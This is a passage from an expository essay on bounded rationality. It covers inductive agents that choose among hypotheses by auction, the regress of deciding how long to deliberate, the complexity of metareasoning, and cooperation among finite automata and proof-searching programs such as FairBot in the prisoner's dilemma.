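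2. Now add a hypothesis that always recommends the sure payment and promises x. It always keeps its promise exactly, so its record is always 0 and never falls. The agent can ignore it only finitely many times, and after that its estimate has to be at least x. Because it doesn't overestimate, its average reward has to be at least the average of x. It could still achieve this by always taking the payment.
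3. Add a hypothesis that always recommends the digit and promises slightly less than one half, such as 0.49. If the agent can't predict the digits, those it tests will average 0.5. The record then rises by about 0.01 per test, so the agent can't go on ignoring this hypothesis either. With further hypotheses that promise 0.499, 0.4999 and so on, its estimate has to approach at least one half.

In the limit, the agent's estimate must therefore be at least the larger of one half and x, and its average reward must match that estimate. If the agent can't predict the digits, it can do this only by taking the digit when x is below one half and the payment when x is above one half, with increasingly rare exceptions.

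Suppose x is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Always taking the digit and always taking the payment both average 0.5, while the agent's eventual policy averages 0.625. In the π bet, the agent takes the certain 0.6. If the payment were 0.4, it would take the digit, a choice the satisficer could not justify. The agent makes both choices without ever giving the digit a probability, because it has learned what betting on such digits pays.

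Oesterheld and colleagues also prove more general results. If one option in each decision has a guaranteed payoff that an efficient program can identify, the agent's average reward will eventually be at least the average guaranteed payoff. An agent that can always decline to bet will therefore not keep losing money to a bookmaker. However, its estimates need not be coherent in the way a logical inductor's prices are, and it is an open question whether that requirement can be added.

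### An auction among the hypotheses

Such an agent would be of little interest if nobody could build one. Oesterheld and colleagues build it by holding an auction before every decision. Each hypothesis has an account that starts at zero, and it goes through these steps:

1. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or the balance of its account if that is lower.
2. The agent takes the option recommended by the highest bidder and uses the winning bid as its own estimate.
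3. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward that the agent obtained.
4. Every hypothesis receives a small allowance.

Suppose one hypothesis recommends the digit and promises 0.9, and another recommends a sure payment of 0.6 and promises 0.6. Late in the series, when the allowances are tiny, the digit hypothesis has 1 in its account and the payment hypothesis has 0.7. The digit hypothesis bids 0.9 and wins, so the agent takes the digit. If the digit is 0, the digit hypothesis's account falls to 0.1. It can then bid only 0.1 in the next round, so the agent takes the payment.

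The digit hypothesis will get further chances because its allowance keeps adding up. To win, it must bid at least 0.6 for an option that pays 0.5 on average, so it loses an average of at least 0.1 per win. If its allowance in round n is 1/n, it receives about 7.5 in total over the first 1,000 rounds, so it can win at most about 75 of them on average. It can win fewer than 150 of the first million on average. The agent never stops testing the hypothesis, but the average loss per round from these tests keeps shrinking.

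Each hypothesis's allowances must add up to an unlimited total, so that it always gets another test if it keeps promising more than the agent's estimate. But the average amount handed out per round must shrink to zero as the rounds go on. For example, an allowance of 1/(n × i²) for hypothesis number i in round n meets both requirements.

The auction limits overestimation because no account can go below zero. The hypotheses can pay out only what they receive in rewards and allowances, so the winning bids can't exceed the rewards by more than the total allowance. This formula gives a total allowance of about 12.3 over the first 1,000 rounds, so the agent's estimates are too high by at most 0.0123 per round on average.

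### How much computing it takes

An agent that follows the best of many programs has to run them, so it needs more computation than any one of them. The collection contains infinitely many hypotheses, but a hypothesis can't win while its account is empty, so the agent can introduce them gradually and run only a finite number in each round.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the extra computing time can be small. If every hypothesis runs in time proportional to g(t) in round t, the agent can run in time proportional to g(t) × q(t), where q grows as slowly as the designer likes, provided it grows without limit. This compares well with AIXItl's factor of 2^l.

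They also prove that the agent needs at least some more time than its hypotheses. Suppose an agent ran as fast as its hypotheses. One hypothesis could then run a copy of the agent, recommend an option that the agent doesn't choose, and promise a reward of 1. Whenever the agent's estimate was below 1, the hypothesis would promise more than that estimate, but the agent would never test the hypothesis because it would never take the recommended option. The agent would therefore fail the second condition, provided that it infinitely often has at least two options and an estimate below 1. The proof of the time hierarchy theorem uses the same trick.

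A slow-growing q also has a drawback, because a useful hypothesis may enter the auction very late. Suppose the agent runs log₂(t) hypotheses in round t. This takes little computation, since the agent runs only about 20 hypotheses in the millionth round. But the hundredth hypothesis doesn't enter the auction until round 2^100, which is about 10^30, even if it is the only one that gives good advice. Introducing one new hypothesis in each round would bring it in after 100 rounds, but the agent would have to run a million programs in the millionth round.

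### Guarantees in the limit and a deadline now

The strongest objection to both theories is that they only guarantee good behaviour eventually, while an agent with a step limit has to act by a certain time. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor is still a logical inductor if all its prices on day 23 are set to zero. The criterion permits any mistakes on a finite number of days, so it provides no reason for someone who has to make the π bet on day 23 to give the digit a probability of one half.

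The same is true of the agent that learns from hypotheses. It could choose at random for its first million decisions and still meet both conditions, as long as it did well enough afterwards. Garrabrant and colleagues also describe a reasoner with more computing power each day, and the auction needs more computation in later rounds to include infinitely many hypotheses. A machine with a fixed number of steps per decision can include only a limited number of them in its auctions.

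Oesterheld and colleagues reply that people may be asking for too much in wanting a theory that explains how best to use ten hours on a particular computer to solve any given problem approximately, or what odds to accept on an unproved conjecture such as Goldbach's, which holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. They write that "such a theory cannot exist", so a theory of bounded rationality has to settle for agents that learn to do well over many decisions.

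This is a good reply to anyone who wants a universal method, because no general theory can identify the best program for a single bet on a digit without computing the digit. But a theory might still offer something useful before the limit. A designer could reasonably ask how much an agent might lose in its first 1,000 decisions.

One can sometimes answer this question for the auction. The bound of 0.0123 on the average overestimate holds after 1,000 rounds, not just in the limit. Finding good advice can take far longer. Under the same allowance formula, the tenth hypothesis receives only 1/(100n) in round n. If an earlier hypothesis always bids 0.5, the tenth can't outbid it until its allowances add up to more than 0.5, which takes about 3 × 10^21 rounds.

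The designer can choose a more generous formula. If the allowance is 1/(√n × i²), the tenth hypothesis can make that bid after about 660 rounds, but the bound on the average overestimate after 1,000 rounds rises from about 0.012 to about 0.10. The criterion of rationality doesn't distinguish between the two agents, because both meet the same two conditions in the limit, but a designer whose agent will make only a few thousand decisions would have good reason to prefer one to the other.

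Much of the learning can also happen before the deadline, as with performance profiles on the second view. Computers have already calculated trillions of digits of π, and a bettor could let an agent practise on those before she faces a digit that nobody can compute. If the remote digits are like the known ones, the agent will already have learned to take the certain 0.6. This works less well for a mathematical question unlike any that people have answered before, because the agent then has to act on its starting estimates, which neither theory constrains.

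## Does deciding how long to think lead to an endless regress?

On the second view, an agent should stop thinking when the expected benefit of another computation is too small to justify the resources it uses. To apply this rule, the agent has to estimate the benefit, which takes more computation. It should then ask whether the estimate is worth making, which also takes time. Icard traces this worry to the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who wrote in 1949 that if acting intelligently required first reflecting on how to act, reflecting intelligently would require first reflecting on how to reflect, and so on without end.

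The argument rests on three claims:

1. It is rational to stop thinking only if one has justified stopping.
2. One can justify stopping only by weighing what more thinking would gain against what it would cost.
3. This weighing is itself a piece of thinking, which one also has to stop at some point.

Together they imply that a rational agent has to complete infinitely many weighings before it acts. Each weighing takes at least one step, so a machine with a limit of a million steps can complete at most a million. No agent with a step limit could then be rational.

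Agents do act, so they don't go through every level of the regress. It is harder to say whether they can be rational without doing so. In *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide*, Lin says that in daily life we stop at some finite point, and that the problem is to explain what would make it rational to stop there.

### The stakes at each level

In the π bet, knowing the digit raises the expected payoff from 0.6 to 0.8. Suppose the bettor thinks computing the digit is equally likely to cost 0.1 or 0.4. The average cost is 0.25, more than the gain of 0.2, so she should take the 0.6. But if she could find out the cost first, she would compute the digit only when it cost 0.1. She would then gain 0.1 half the time, so finding out is worth 0.05.

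Now suppose finding out the cost will itself cost either 0.02 or 0.10, again with equal probability. The average is 0.06, so she shouldn't bother. If she could learn in advance which it was, she would gain 0.03 half the time, an average gain of 0.015.

The amount at stake has fallen from 0.2 to 0.05 to 0.015. As with ordinary computations, the total she can gain limits how many levels are worth going through. If each level subtracts at least 0.01 from that gain, the limit is 20.

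This limits how far it is worth going, but the bettor still has to decide where to stop within that limit. If she must justify that decision by weighing the options again, the regress continues.

### Lipman's completed list of options

Economists ran into the regress when they tried to explain imperfect choices as the result of an optimal decision procedure. Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, explains why this looks inconsistent. If an agent chooses its actions imperfectly because choosing better takes more effort, why would it choose its decision procedure perfectly?

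In his example, an agent can have either $100 or an amount that depends on a difficult calculation. That amount could be $0 if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 otherwise. Lipman treats the answer as uncertain until the agent has worked it out, much as Hacking did. He then builds up a list of the agent's options:

- At level 0, the list contains the two payments, and the agent is uncertain which is larger.
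- Level 1 adds ways of reducing that uncertainty, such as testing the number on a computer. The agent may be uncertain about these too, for example about how long the test will take.
- Level 2 adds ways of reducing the new uncertainty, such as buying a book of algorithms, and so on.

Lipman asks whether the list is ever complete. Write U(O) for the agent's uncertainty about a set of options O, and D(U(O)) for the actions together with every procedure the agent could use to reduce that uncertainty. The list is complete when

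O = D(U(O))

An infinite sequence of levels may not be enough. There can be a procedure that runs a computation from level 1, then one from level 2, and so on forever. This procedure belongs to no finite level, and adding it creates new uncertainty. Lipman therefore continues with transfinite ordinals, which extend counting past an infinite sequence. He proves that the list eventually stops growing. The agent then takes whichever option it perceives as best, which could well be to act at once.

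The agent in this model doesn't climb through the levels. The economist does, in order to describe the agent's options correctly.

The proof requires the agent's view of an option to stay the same when the economist adds other options to the list. It also limits how many levels of uncertainty a single computation can draw on. Without such a limit, the procedures would always outnumber the states that describe the agent's uncertainty, and no list could be complete. The ordinary infinite sequence is enough if this limit is finite, each computation has finitely many possible results, and the number of computations has a finite bound. An agent with a step limit would normally meet these conditions.

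Lipman shows that economists can consistently describe a limited agent as choosing the best procedure given its own perceptions, but not that the agent chooses well. He proves that a complete list exists without showing how to construct it, and he takes the agent's perceptions as given, however wrong they are. If an agent mistakenly believes that testing the number would take a year, it will accept the $100, and this choice will be optimal in the model.

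The model also assumes that the agent can pick the best-looking option from a possibly infinite list without computing anything, just as ideal decision theory assumes for ordinary actions. Lipman defends this by arguing that an agent's perceptions are its gut-level view before any computation, and that nothing else could explain its choices. His argument is reasonable for predicting behaviour, but a gut-level view can be a poor reason to stop thinking.

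### Stopping by reflex

Icard describes how an agent could think about its own thinking at any level and still stop. Before it starts thinking, and after each piece of thinking, the agent runs a quick check that returns either "think" or "act". The check uses a few simple cues, such as how much is at stake and how much time has passed. If the result is "think", the agent can take up any question, including how best to approach an earlier one.

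The check ends the regress because it works like a reflex. It requires no earlier step, and the agent can ignore the small amount of computation it takes. For example, a driver heading for a fork at high speed doesn't deliberate about whether to deliberate. Icard expected agents of this kind to do well but left the tests for later work.

A reflex explains how an agent stops deliberating, but a bad reflex would also end the regress. Lin addresses when stopping is rational. Roughly, an agent may stop at a finite level once further deliberation is no longer clearly better than taking one of the available actions, without having to prove that acting is better. The bettor who can't see a clear benefit in investigating how much computation the digit requires may take the 0.6.

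Bayesian theory tells an agent to maximise expected utility given its probabilities, and adaptive rationality judges a way of deciding by how well it suits the environment. Lin thinks his solution suggests a new way of looking at both. One way to combine them is to use Bayesian theory to assess the choice an agent makes with the beliefs it has when it stops thinking, and adaptive rationality to assess its habit of stopping at that point.

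The weak point is the word "clearly", because an agent that is bad at noticing when thinking would help will nearly always be allowed to stop at once. To rule this out, we have to assess how well the agent notices when thinking would help, which is again a question about the quality of the reflex.

### Good thinking that leads to a bad choice

Thorstad (2022), in *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, discusses the regress together with another puzzle. A traveller takes the first hotel she finds that costs less than $150, is within five miles of her conference, has at least three stars and serves breakfast. This is a sensible way to save effort, but it leads her to reject an excellent $100 hotel six miles away and book a barely acceptable one near her price limit. She seems to have been rational in choosing irrationally. The economist Frank Knight accepted this conclusion in 1921, writing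 that it is rational to be irrational when deliberation is more trouble than it is worth.

Thorstad avoids the paradox by judging each level independently. The booking was irrational because a better hotel was available, but her way of searching was still rational if no other way had a higher expected utility, counting the effort it takes.

He applies the same idea to a well-known question. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people quickly answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Suppose such quick answers are wrong 5% of the time, an error loses 1 unit of utility, and checking an answer loses 0.1. Checking every answer then loses 0.1 per question, while never checking loses 0.05 on average. If nothing distinguishes the risky questions from the others, it is rational not to check, even though the wrong answer about the ball then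 goes uncorrected.

Thorstad treats how to act, how to deliberate and how to choose a way of deliberating as separate problems at successive levels. Each can have a best solution without the agent solving the others. At the twelfth level, for instance, the best solution may be not to deliberate at that level. He also thinks people may face only the first few levels, because they can't respond to reasons at higher ones.

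This proposal is more convincing than an earlier one by the philosopher Jon Elster, who suggested stopping the regress at some level and satisficing. Thorstad replies that a satisficer still has to set an aspiration level and decide in what order to look at the options, and people can and do deliberate about both.

Thorstad's solution is to deny that an agent must justify stopping by its own weighing. Stopping can be rational because it is in fact the best policy, whether or not the agent has worked this out. But his standard is demanding, since any way of deliberating that falls short of the best is irrational. In effect, he applies the first view's distinction between a standard and a method to thinking itself, and his solution has the same drawback. Icard compares the situation to a maze. Someone at the entrance is physically able to walk straight to the goal, and in a sense she should,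 but telling her so doesn't help if she doesn't know the way.

### Choosing the whole program once

Russell and Subramanian avoid the regress by judging whole programs instead of individual acts of thought. A program that reflects on its own reasoning at nine levels belongs to the same finite set of programs as one that never does. Bounded optimality ranks both by how well they perform on the machine, taking into account the time they use. There is no further level outside this set, and the agent doesn't have to justify anything while it runs.

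The designer still has to decide how long to keep looking for a better program. This is the same question again, although, as Das pointed out, she faces it only once. If she expects the search to improve the average result by 0.01 and the agent will make 100,000 decisions, the search is worth up to 1,000, in the same units as the result.

### Choosing what to think about can be harder than thinking

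Conitzer and Sandholm prove, in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, that deciding what to think about can be very hard even when the thinking itself is simple. An agent therefore can't assume that each level of reasoning will be easier than the one below, so that the questions become trivial after a few levels. The paper studies three problems.

In one example, a newspaper company has until 5 a.m. to improve its delivery routes in three cities. It has an anytime algorithm and knows exactly how much each hour of computing would save in each city. With five hours, it can save at most 2.5, for example by spending three hours on the first city and two on the second. With six hours, it can save 4, but only with a completely different plan that spends all six on the third city.

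Deciding whether a given total saving is possible is NP-complete, even though nothing in the problem is uncertain. In the proof, algorithm i needs cᵢ steps of preparation before it makes progress, and then gains one point per step, up to vᵢ points. The agent has C + V steps and wants V points. Gaining the points takes V steps, which leaves C for preparation, so the agent must find a set of algorithms that together need at most C steps of preparation and offer at least V points. This is the knapsack problem, an NP-complete problem in which one packs items of different weights and values into a bag with a weight limit. Boddy and Dean's scheduling method avoids this difficulty because it assumes diminishing returns, which rule out a preparation phase.

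In another problem, a robot can dig for gold, silver or copper at three different sites, or not dig. It has five units of time for tests. The gold and copper tests take two units each, and the silver test takes three. The best plan is to test for silver first, then for gold if there is silver and for copper if there isn't. Conitzer and Sandholm prove that finding just the best first test is NP-hard in general. The problem remains NP-hard even if each option allows only one test with two possible results, and every option turns out to be worth −1, 0 or 1.

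In the last problem, a robot is at the edge of a gap that is equally likely to be a staircase, a hole or a canyon. Going down a staircase is worth 2, jumping over a hole is worth 1, and walking away is worth 0. A wrong guess destroys the robot, so it has to be certain before it proceeds. It can check whether it is indoors, drop an object and listen for it to land, or see whether it can walk around the gap. If it has time for only one test, it should check whether it is indoors, but if it has time for two, it should drop the object first.

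Planning such tests is NP-hard even when the true state determines every result. It is PSPACE-hard when a test can give different results in the same state.

The amount at stake therefore shrinks from one level to the next, but the amount of computation may not. An agent that insisted on controlling its thinking perfectly could use more computation on that control than on the decision itself.

### What an imperfect controller can achieve

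Conitzer and Sandholm show that no fast method finds the best plan in every case, unless P = NP. They say their results are not an argument against metareasoning. An agent may do well with a plan that is nearly the best, as the digging robot's options show.

| Plan | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Dig for silver without testing | 1.50 |
| Test for gold, then for silver unless the gold test is positive | 2.23 |
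| Test for silver and copper, whatever the results | 2.25 |
| Best plan | 2.28 |

A robot that always runs the silver and copper tests gets 96% of the improvement the best plan offers, without having to think about which test to run.

Rough planning can also take little computation. Suppose an agent divides 1,000 seconds among 20 problems in whole seconds. Finding the best division by adding one problem at a time takes about ten million operations, or a hundredth of a second at a billion operations a second. The same method would take far too long if the agent allocated its 10^12 operations individually, but the agent has little reason to be so precise.

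A controller that uses little computation isn't always good enough. The robot at the gap has time for two tests, but if it plans only one test ahead, it first checks whether it is indoors, and its expected value is 0.33. The best plan gives 0.42. We can't determine from complexity theory whether such a loss is acceptable, because that depends on how much computation it would take to find the better plan.

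### When a stopping rule can go unexamined

An agent that always acts on its first impulse also avoids the regress, so avoiding it is not enough to make a stopping rule rational. We still need a criterion for which rules an agent may follow without examining them.

One possible answer is that an agent may leave a rule unexamined if examining it would reduce the agent's payoff by more than a better rule could add. It is sometimes easy to tell that this condition holds. If the digging robot knew exactly what was at all three sites, its expected payoff would be 2.59. Its fixed plan already gives 2.25, so no way of choosing tests could add more than 0.34. If looking for a better plan would reduce the payoff by more than that, the robot is right not to look. This calculation takes a few lines of arithmetic and doesn't require finding the best plan. But if the robot will dig at 1,000 similar sets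 of sites, a better plan could add as much as 340 in total, so the robot has much less reason not to look for one.

The agent can't check this condition before every decision, because the check is a computation too, so the condition has to justify the rule just by being true. That seems too lenient, because it would also justify someone who stops thinking when a coin lands heads and happens to stop at the right moment. One could exclude this case by also requiring that the agent follow the rule because it has worked in similar decisions, either in its own experience or in its designer's tests. But then one would have to say which decisions count as similar, a difficulty that bounded optimality also has.

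People who accept the criterion might still disagree about whether the agent has to know its stopping rule's track record. If it does, it must recall the record and judge whether it applies to the present case, which starts the regress again. If it doesn't, one can assess whether the rule is justified by measuring how well it performs and how much computation it would take to find a better one.

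## Is a limit on computation only ever a loss?

A faster computer might help the digging robot find a better plan, and it could not force the robot to accept a worse one. Suppose a new machine can run every program that the old machine could run, with the same results, if necessary by waiting. The best program for the old machine is then still available. If L is the set of programs for the old machine, L′ is the larger set for the new one, and V(l) is the average result of program l, then

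max V(l) over L′ ≥ max V(l) over L

Extra computing therefore can't lower the best result that an agent acting alone can achieve, provided the agent gives up nothing to get it. The agent may still do worse in practice, because it may pick a worse program from the larger set it can now run. Regression took more calculation than take-the-best and predicted new cases less well, but a computer that can run a regression can also run take-the-best.

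The inequality assumes that V(l) stays the same when the agent gets the new machine. This can fail when other agents respond to what the agent can compute, or when something in the environment predicts its choice. The agent can still run the old program, but the result may be worse because others now treat the agent differently.

### A game with a known last round

The best-known examples come from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. With the payoffs that Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, uses, each player receives:

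| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 |

Defecting earns 1 more whatever the other player does, so both players defect and get 1 each, although they would get 2 each if both cooperated.

Now suppose they play ten rounds and know that the tenth is the last. In the tenth round, neither has any future cooperation to protect, so both defect. Both can foresee this, so nothing they do in the ninth round affects the tenth, and they defect in the ninth as well. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Players with unlimited computing power therefore get 10 points each instead of 20. Neyman's *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* contrasts this with experiments, in which real players achieve some cooperation.

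Neyman limits each player to a finite automaton, the simple machine that Halpern and colleagues used to model a single decision maker. Each state has its own move, and the signals are the other player's moves. The strategy tit for tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. It needs only two states, one for cooperating and one for defecting.

Every defection against tit for tat gains 1 point immediately. Unless it comes in the last round, it also loses 2 points in the next round, when tit for tat defects in return. The only way to get more than 20 points is to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth, which gives 21. An automaton needs ten states to do this, because it has to distinguish the tenth round from the first nine. If both players are limited to nine states, neither can improve on tit for tat, and they can cooperate throughout.

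Limiting both players to nine states can thus gain each 10 points. With 1,023 states, an automaton can carry out any strategy for the ten-round game, because it can have a separate state for every series of moves the other player might have made. The argument for defecting in every round then applies again.

### Near-cooperation with more states than rounds

It might seem that cooperation survives only if the players can't count to the last round. Neyman proved in 1985 that it can survive with far more states than that. Let T be the number of rounds, and let m₁ and m₂ be the numbers of states that the two players may use. For any whole number k, if T is large enough and

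T^(1/k) ≤ m₁, m₂ ≤ T^k

then the game has an equilibrium in which the average payoff per round is within 1/k of the payoff for full cooperation. Take k = 10, and suppose that a million rounds are enough. Each player can then have anywhere from 4 to 10^60 states, and both can still average at least 1.9 points per round.

Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis published a proof in 1994 that explains how this is possible. The University of Illinois' *Rationality and Complexity*, a set of course slides, outlines the strategy:

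1. Each player starts with a random series of cooperations and defections, called a business card.
2. The players spend as many rounds again evening out any difference in score that the cards caused.
3. They cooperate for a long stretch, then "read back" a series of moves computed from both cards, and repeat this cycle until the game ends.
4. If either player departs from the pattern, the other defects for the rest of the game.

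The cards use up memory that a player could otherwise use to count rounds. In a simplified example, each card has 10 moves, and a cycle has 990 rounds of cooperation and 10 of reading back. The other player's card could be any of 2^10 = 1,024. An automaton needs a separate state for each combination of card received and position in the cycle, or about 1,024 × 1,000 ≈ 1 million states.

A game of 100 cycles has about 100,000 rounds, so an automaton with a million states has ten times as many states as there are rounds. But to defect at the very end, it also has to track which cycle it is in, which takes about 99,000 more states for just one card. With no states to spare, the automaton can get them only by no longer storing roughly 99 other cards. It would then have roughly a 10% chance of failing the first reading and losing nearly all the later gains from cooperation, in return for a tiny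 chance of gaining a point at the end.

Later theorems are more general. According to *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, a limit on one player is enough, provided that this limit grows more slowly than exponentially with the number of rounds and that both players' limits are at least the number of rounds. A computer with b bits of memory has 2^b states, so the first condition roughly means that this player's memory in bits is small compared with the number of rounds. Neyman adds that if every player's limit grows exponentially at a fast enough rate, the equilibria are the same as in the unlimited game.

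These results show only that cooperation is possible. Two automata that always defect are also in equilibrium, however few states they have. Yue and Mengrui, in *On Complexity as Bounded Rationality*, call the cooperative result "fragile" because a player with a larger automaton could get a higher payoff. *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma* also objects that this kind of cooperation works by using up the machine's capacity and would break down if there were any noise. In the business-card strategy, for example, a single mistaken move leads to defection for the rest of the game.

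A limit on memory is also a disadvantage when the players' interests are opposed. In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ. A player with a large enough automaton can eventually predict a smaller automaton and win every round. But Elchanan Ben-Porath proved that this takes exponentially more states. If the larger automaton has only the square of the smaller one's number of states, for example, it gains almost nothing in a long game between large automata.

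### When complexity has a price

Halpern and colleagues trace two ways of modelling players with limited computation to Neyman, who caps how much computation a player can use, and Ariel Rubinstein, who lowers a player's utility for using more. The two methods could lead to the same program in one-person decisions, but they can have opposite effects in games.

Rubinstein (1986), in *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied a game with no last round. Players with no limit on computation can cooperate in this game because each can threaten to punish the other for defecting. Rubinstein's players choose automata to play for them. They prefer the automaton with the higher average payoff, and if two earn the same average, the one with fewer states. He requires that neither player wants to switch automata at any point in the game.

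This very small penalty makes full cooperation impossible. If both players use tit for tat, they always cooperate and never enter the state for defecting. Each player can therefore drop that state without losing any payoff. But a player who has dropped it can no longer punish, so the other can defect freely.

Two automata could keep the punishing state in use by defecting once at the start, as a demonstration, and then cooperating. This doesn't help either, because the players would drop the state once it became redundant after the first round. In Rubinstein's version, mutual cooperation pays 2 each, mutual defection pays 0, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other player gets −1. The players can still do better than mutual defection by taking turns exploiting each other, for an average of up to 1 each. Rubinstein compares the result to institutions and human abilities that decay when people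 don't use them.

Whether a penalty on states hurts cooperation depends on which states it covers. Suppose that in the ten-round game the first two states carry no penalty and each further state subtracts 0.2 points. Counting to the last round takes eight more states than tit for tat, so a player who counts loses 1.6 points to gain 1. Tit for tat is therefore a best reply to itself again. *Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014) also explains why people cooperate in games with a known last round by subtracting a penalty for computation.

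Halpern and Pass show that deducting points for computation can leave a game with no equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors without deductions, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose each move with probability one third. Suppose players lose 1 point for using a strategy that always makes the same move and 2 points for using one that randomises. Whatever the opponent does, some fixed move scores at least as well as randomising before the deduction, and its deduction is 1 point smaller. In an equilibrium, both players would therefore have to use fixed moves. But if both moves are fixed, at least one player isn't winning and would do better to switch to the move that beats the other's.

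*Game Theory with Costly Computation* (2008), an earlier version of the work, describes a less artificial case, in which the first 10,000 steps are free and the players randomise by tossing coins. A player can toss twice and play rock on two heads, paper on heads then tails, and scissors on tails then heads. After two tails she starts again. No fixed number of tosses gives probabilities of exactly one third, because every probability it gives is a whole number divided by a power of 2. So this game has no equilibrium either.

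The practical loss is small, though. The chance of getting two tails ten times in a row is about one in a million, so if the player then plays rock, her opponent can gain only about a millionth of a point by exploiting it. According to *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* (2015), games of this kind always have an equilibrium if randomising is free.

### Programs that read each other

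Even in a single round, two programs can cooperate if each can read the other's code before it moves. Moshe Tennenholtz studied this version of the prisoner's dilemma in 2004. One of his programs cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players use it, they get 2 each, and if only one of them switches to another program, that player gets at most 1. Tennenholtz called a pair of programs like this a program equilibrium.

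Critch points out that this program is very fragile. If one copy has an added comment or is written in a different programming language, both players defect. He therefore studies a program called FairBot, which looks for a mathematical proof that the opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot with limit k searches all proofs of up to k characters. It cooperates if it finds such a proof and defects otherwise.

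When FairBot plays against a copy of itself, both copies cooperate if k is large enough, even though one would expect both proof searches to fail, since each copy cooperates only if it can prove that the other does. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen, and none at first gave both the right answer and a valid argument for it.

The reason is a version of Löb's theorem, a result in logic from the 1950s. Write □p for "there is a proof of p". Löb's theorem states that if one can prove □p → p ("if p has a proof, then p is true"), one can prove p itself. The original theorem sets no limit on the length of proofs. Critch proved a version with a limit. Write □ₙp for "there is a proof of p with at most n characters". For a claim p(k) about the number k, and a function f that grows fast enough,

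if one can prove that □_f(k) p(k) → p(k) for every k, then one can prove p(k) for every k above some threshold.

In FairBot's case, p(k) is the claim that FairBot with limit k cooperates with its copy. A proof of p(k) within the limit would make FairBot cooperate, so the condition holds by the program's definition. The argument then goes roughly as follows:

1. Construct a statement S(k) that refers to itself: "If S(k) has a short proof, FairBot cooperates." Here "short" means well below k characters, by a margin that grows with k.
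2. Suppose S(k) does have a short proof. One can then also prove that this short proof exists, by checking it, and this second proof isn't much longer. Together the two proofs establish that FairBot cooperates, in fewer than k characters.
3. FairBot's search would find this combined proof, so FairBot would cooperate. We have now shown that if S(k) has a short proof, FairBot cooperates. But that is exactly what S(k) states, so we have proved S(k).
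4. This proof is the same for every k except where it mentions k, so its length grows only with the number of digits in k. For large k, it counts as short. S(k) therefore has a short proof, and FairBot cooperates.

Cooperation survives the limit because the limit grows much faster than the length of the proof. Raising k from a million to a billion makes the limit a thousand times larger but adds only about ten binary digits to k.

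Critch extends the result to any two programs, not just copies, that each cooperate whenever they find a proof, within their limits, that the other will. The result holds as long as the limits are large enough and leave some extra room for an opponent whose program is long. Assuming the proof system proves no falsehoods, FairBot is also safe from exploitation, because if its opponent is going to defect, there is no proof that the opponent will cooperate, so FairBot defects too.

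The limit applies to the length of proofs rather than the number of steps. Even with a two-symbol alphabet, there are 2^1000 strings of 1,000 characters, so a program that tried them all would never finish in practice. A real agent would need to search more efficiently, or get the proof from someone else and check it.

Unlike Neyman's theorem, Critch's doesn't show that a limit helps. Mihály Bárász and colleagues had already found similar cooperation among idealised agents with no limit on their proofs, and FairBot defects if its limit is too low. The players benefit because they can read each other's programs, and a higher limit makes it easier for them to use what they read.

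Critch also considers the objection that FairBot should defect once it has proved that its opponent will cooperate, since defecting would seem to earn 3 instead of 2. He replies that this outcome is impossible, because if FairBot's code led it to defect here, its opponent, which searches for a proof about that same code, would not have cooperated.

### An offer that punishes a correct prediction

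An option's reward can also depend on what the agent's program chooses when there is no second player. In the Simplified Adversarial Offer, described by Oesterheld and colleagues, the first option gives a reward of 1/2. The second gives 1 if the agent's program, run on this same decision, takes the first option, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a logically omniscient agent always takes the option with the highest payoff. Its program is deterministic, so it already knows which option it will take. If it knows it will take the first, it knows the second pays 1, so it takes the second. If it knows it will take the second, it knows the second pays 0, so it takes the first. Either way, it takes the option it knew it would not take, which is a contradiction. In this case, no agent can be logically omniscient and also follow ideal decision theory.

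The bounded inductive agent of the fifth view avoids the contradiction because it doesn't have to decide what the option it rejects would have paid. Suppose it receives this offer repeatedly. As with the sure payment in the repeated π bet, a hypothesis that recommends the first option and promises 1/2 is always correct, so the agent must average at least 1/2 in the long run. The second option pays 0 whenever the agent takes it, so the share of decisions in which the agent takes it must shrink toward zero.

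Many theories of learning instead measure regret, the difference between what an agent received and what it could have received from another option. An agent that always takes the first option has a regret of 1/2 every time, because the second would have given it 1, even though it could never have collected that 1. Oesterheld and colleagues note that no agent can keep its average regret near zero here unless it has a source of randomness that the environment can't predict.

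They also let two of these agents play a game against each other repeatedly. A player's guaranteed payoff is the most it can secure with a fixed move, whatever the other does. In the prisoner's dilemma this is 1, which a player can secure by defecting. They prove a folk theorem that for any pattern of joint play that gives both players more than their guaranteed payoffs, there are bounded inductive agents whose play settles arbitrarily close to it. They also prove that if the agents consider at least the simplest hypotheses, neither averages less than its guaranteed payoff in the long run.

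Two such agents can therefore learn to cooperate, although each tries to maximise only its reward in the current round. They don't look ahead, so fear of later punishment can't be their reason to cooperate, as it is for players in ordinary repeated games. Cooperation can last if, for example, both agents happen to test defecting in the same rounds. A hypothesis that recommends defecting and predicts a reward of 3 then earns only 1 in each test, so its record keeps getting worse and the agents can go on ignoring it.

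The theorem allows cooperation but doesn't favour it, since play could also settle on a pattern that gives each player barely more than 1. Oesterheld and colleagues contrast this result with standard learning methods such as regret minimisation, which always end in mutual defection.

### Fixing a policy before thinking further

Logical inductors, the markets that price mathematical claims, have more trouble with decisions of this kind. Scott Garrabrant described two obstacles in 2017. The first is the problem from the fifth view, that the market is unreliable about options the agent never takes. Suppose the agent can have $5 or $10, and its market implies that taking the $10 would leave it with nothing, so it takes the $5. Since it never takes the $10, no trader can make money by correcting the mistaken price, and the agent may take the $5 forever.

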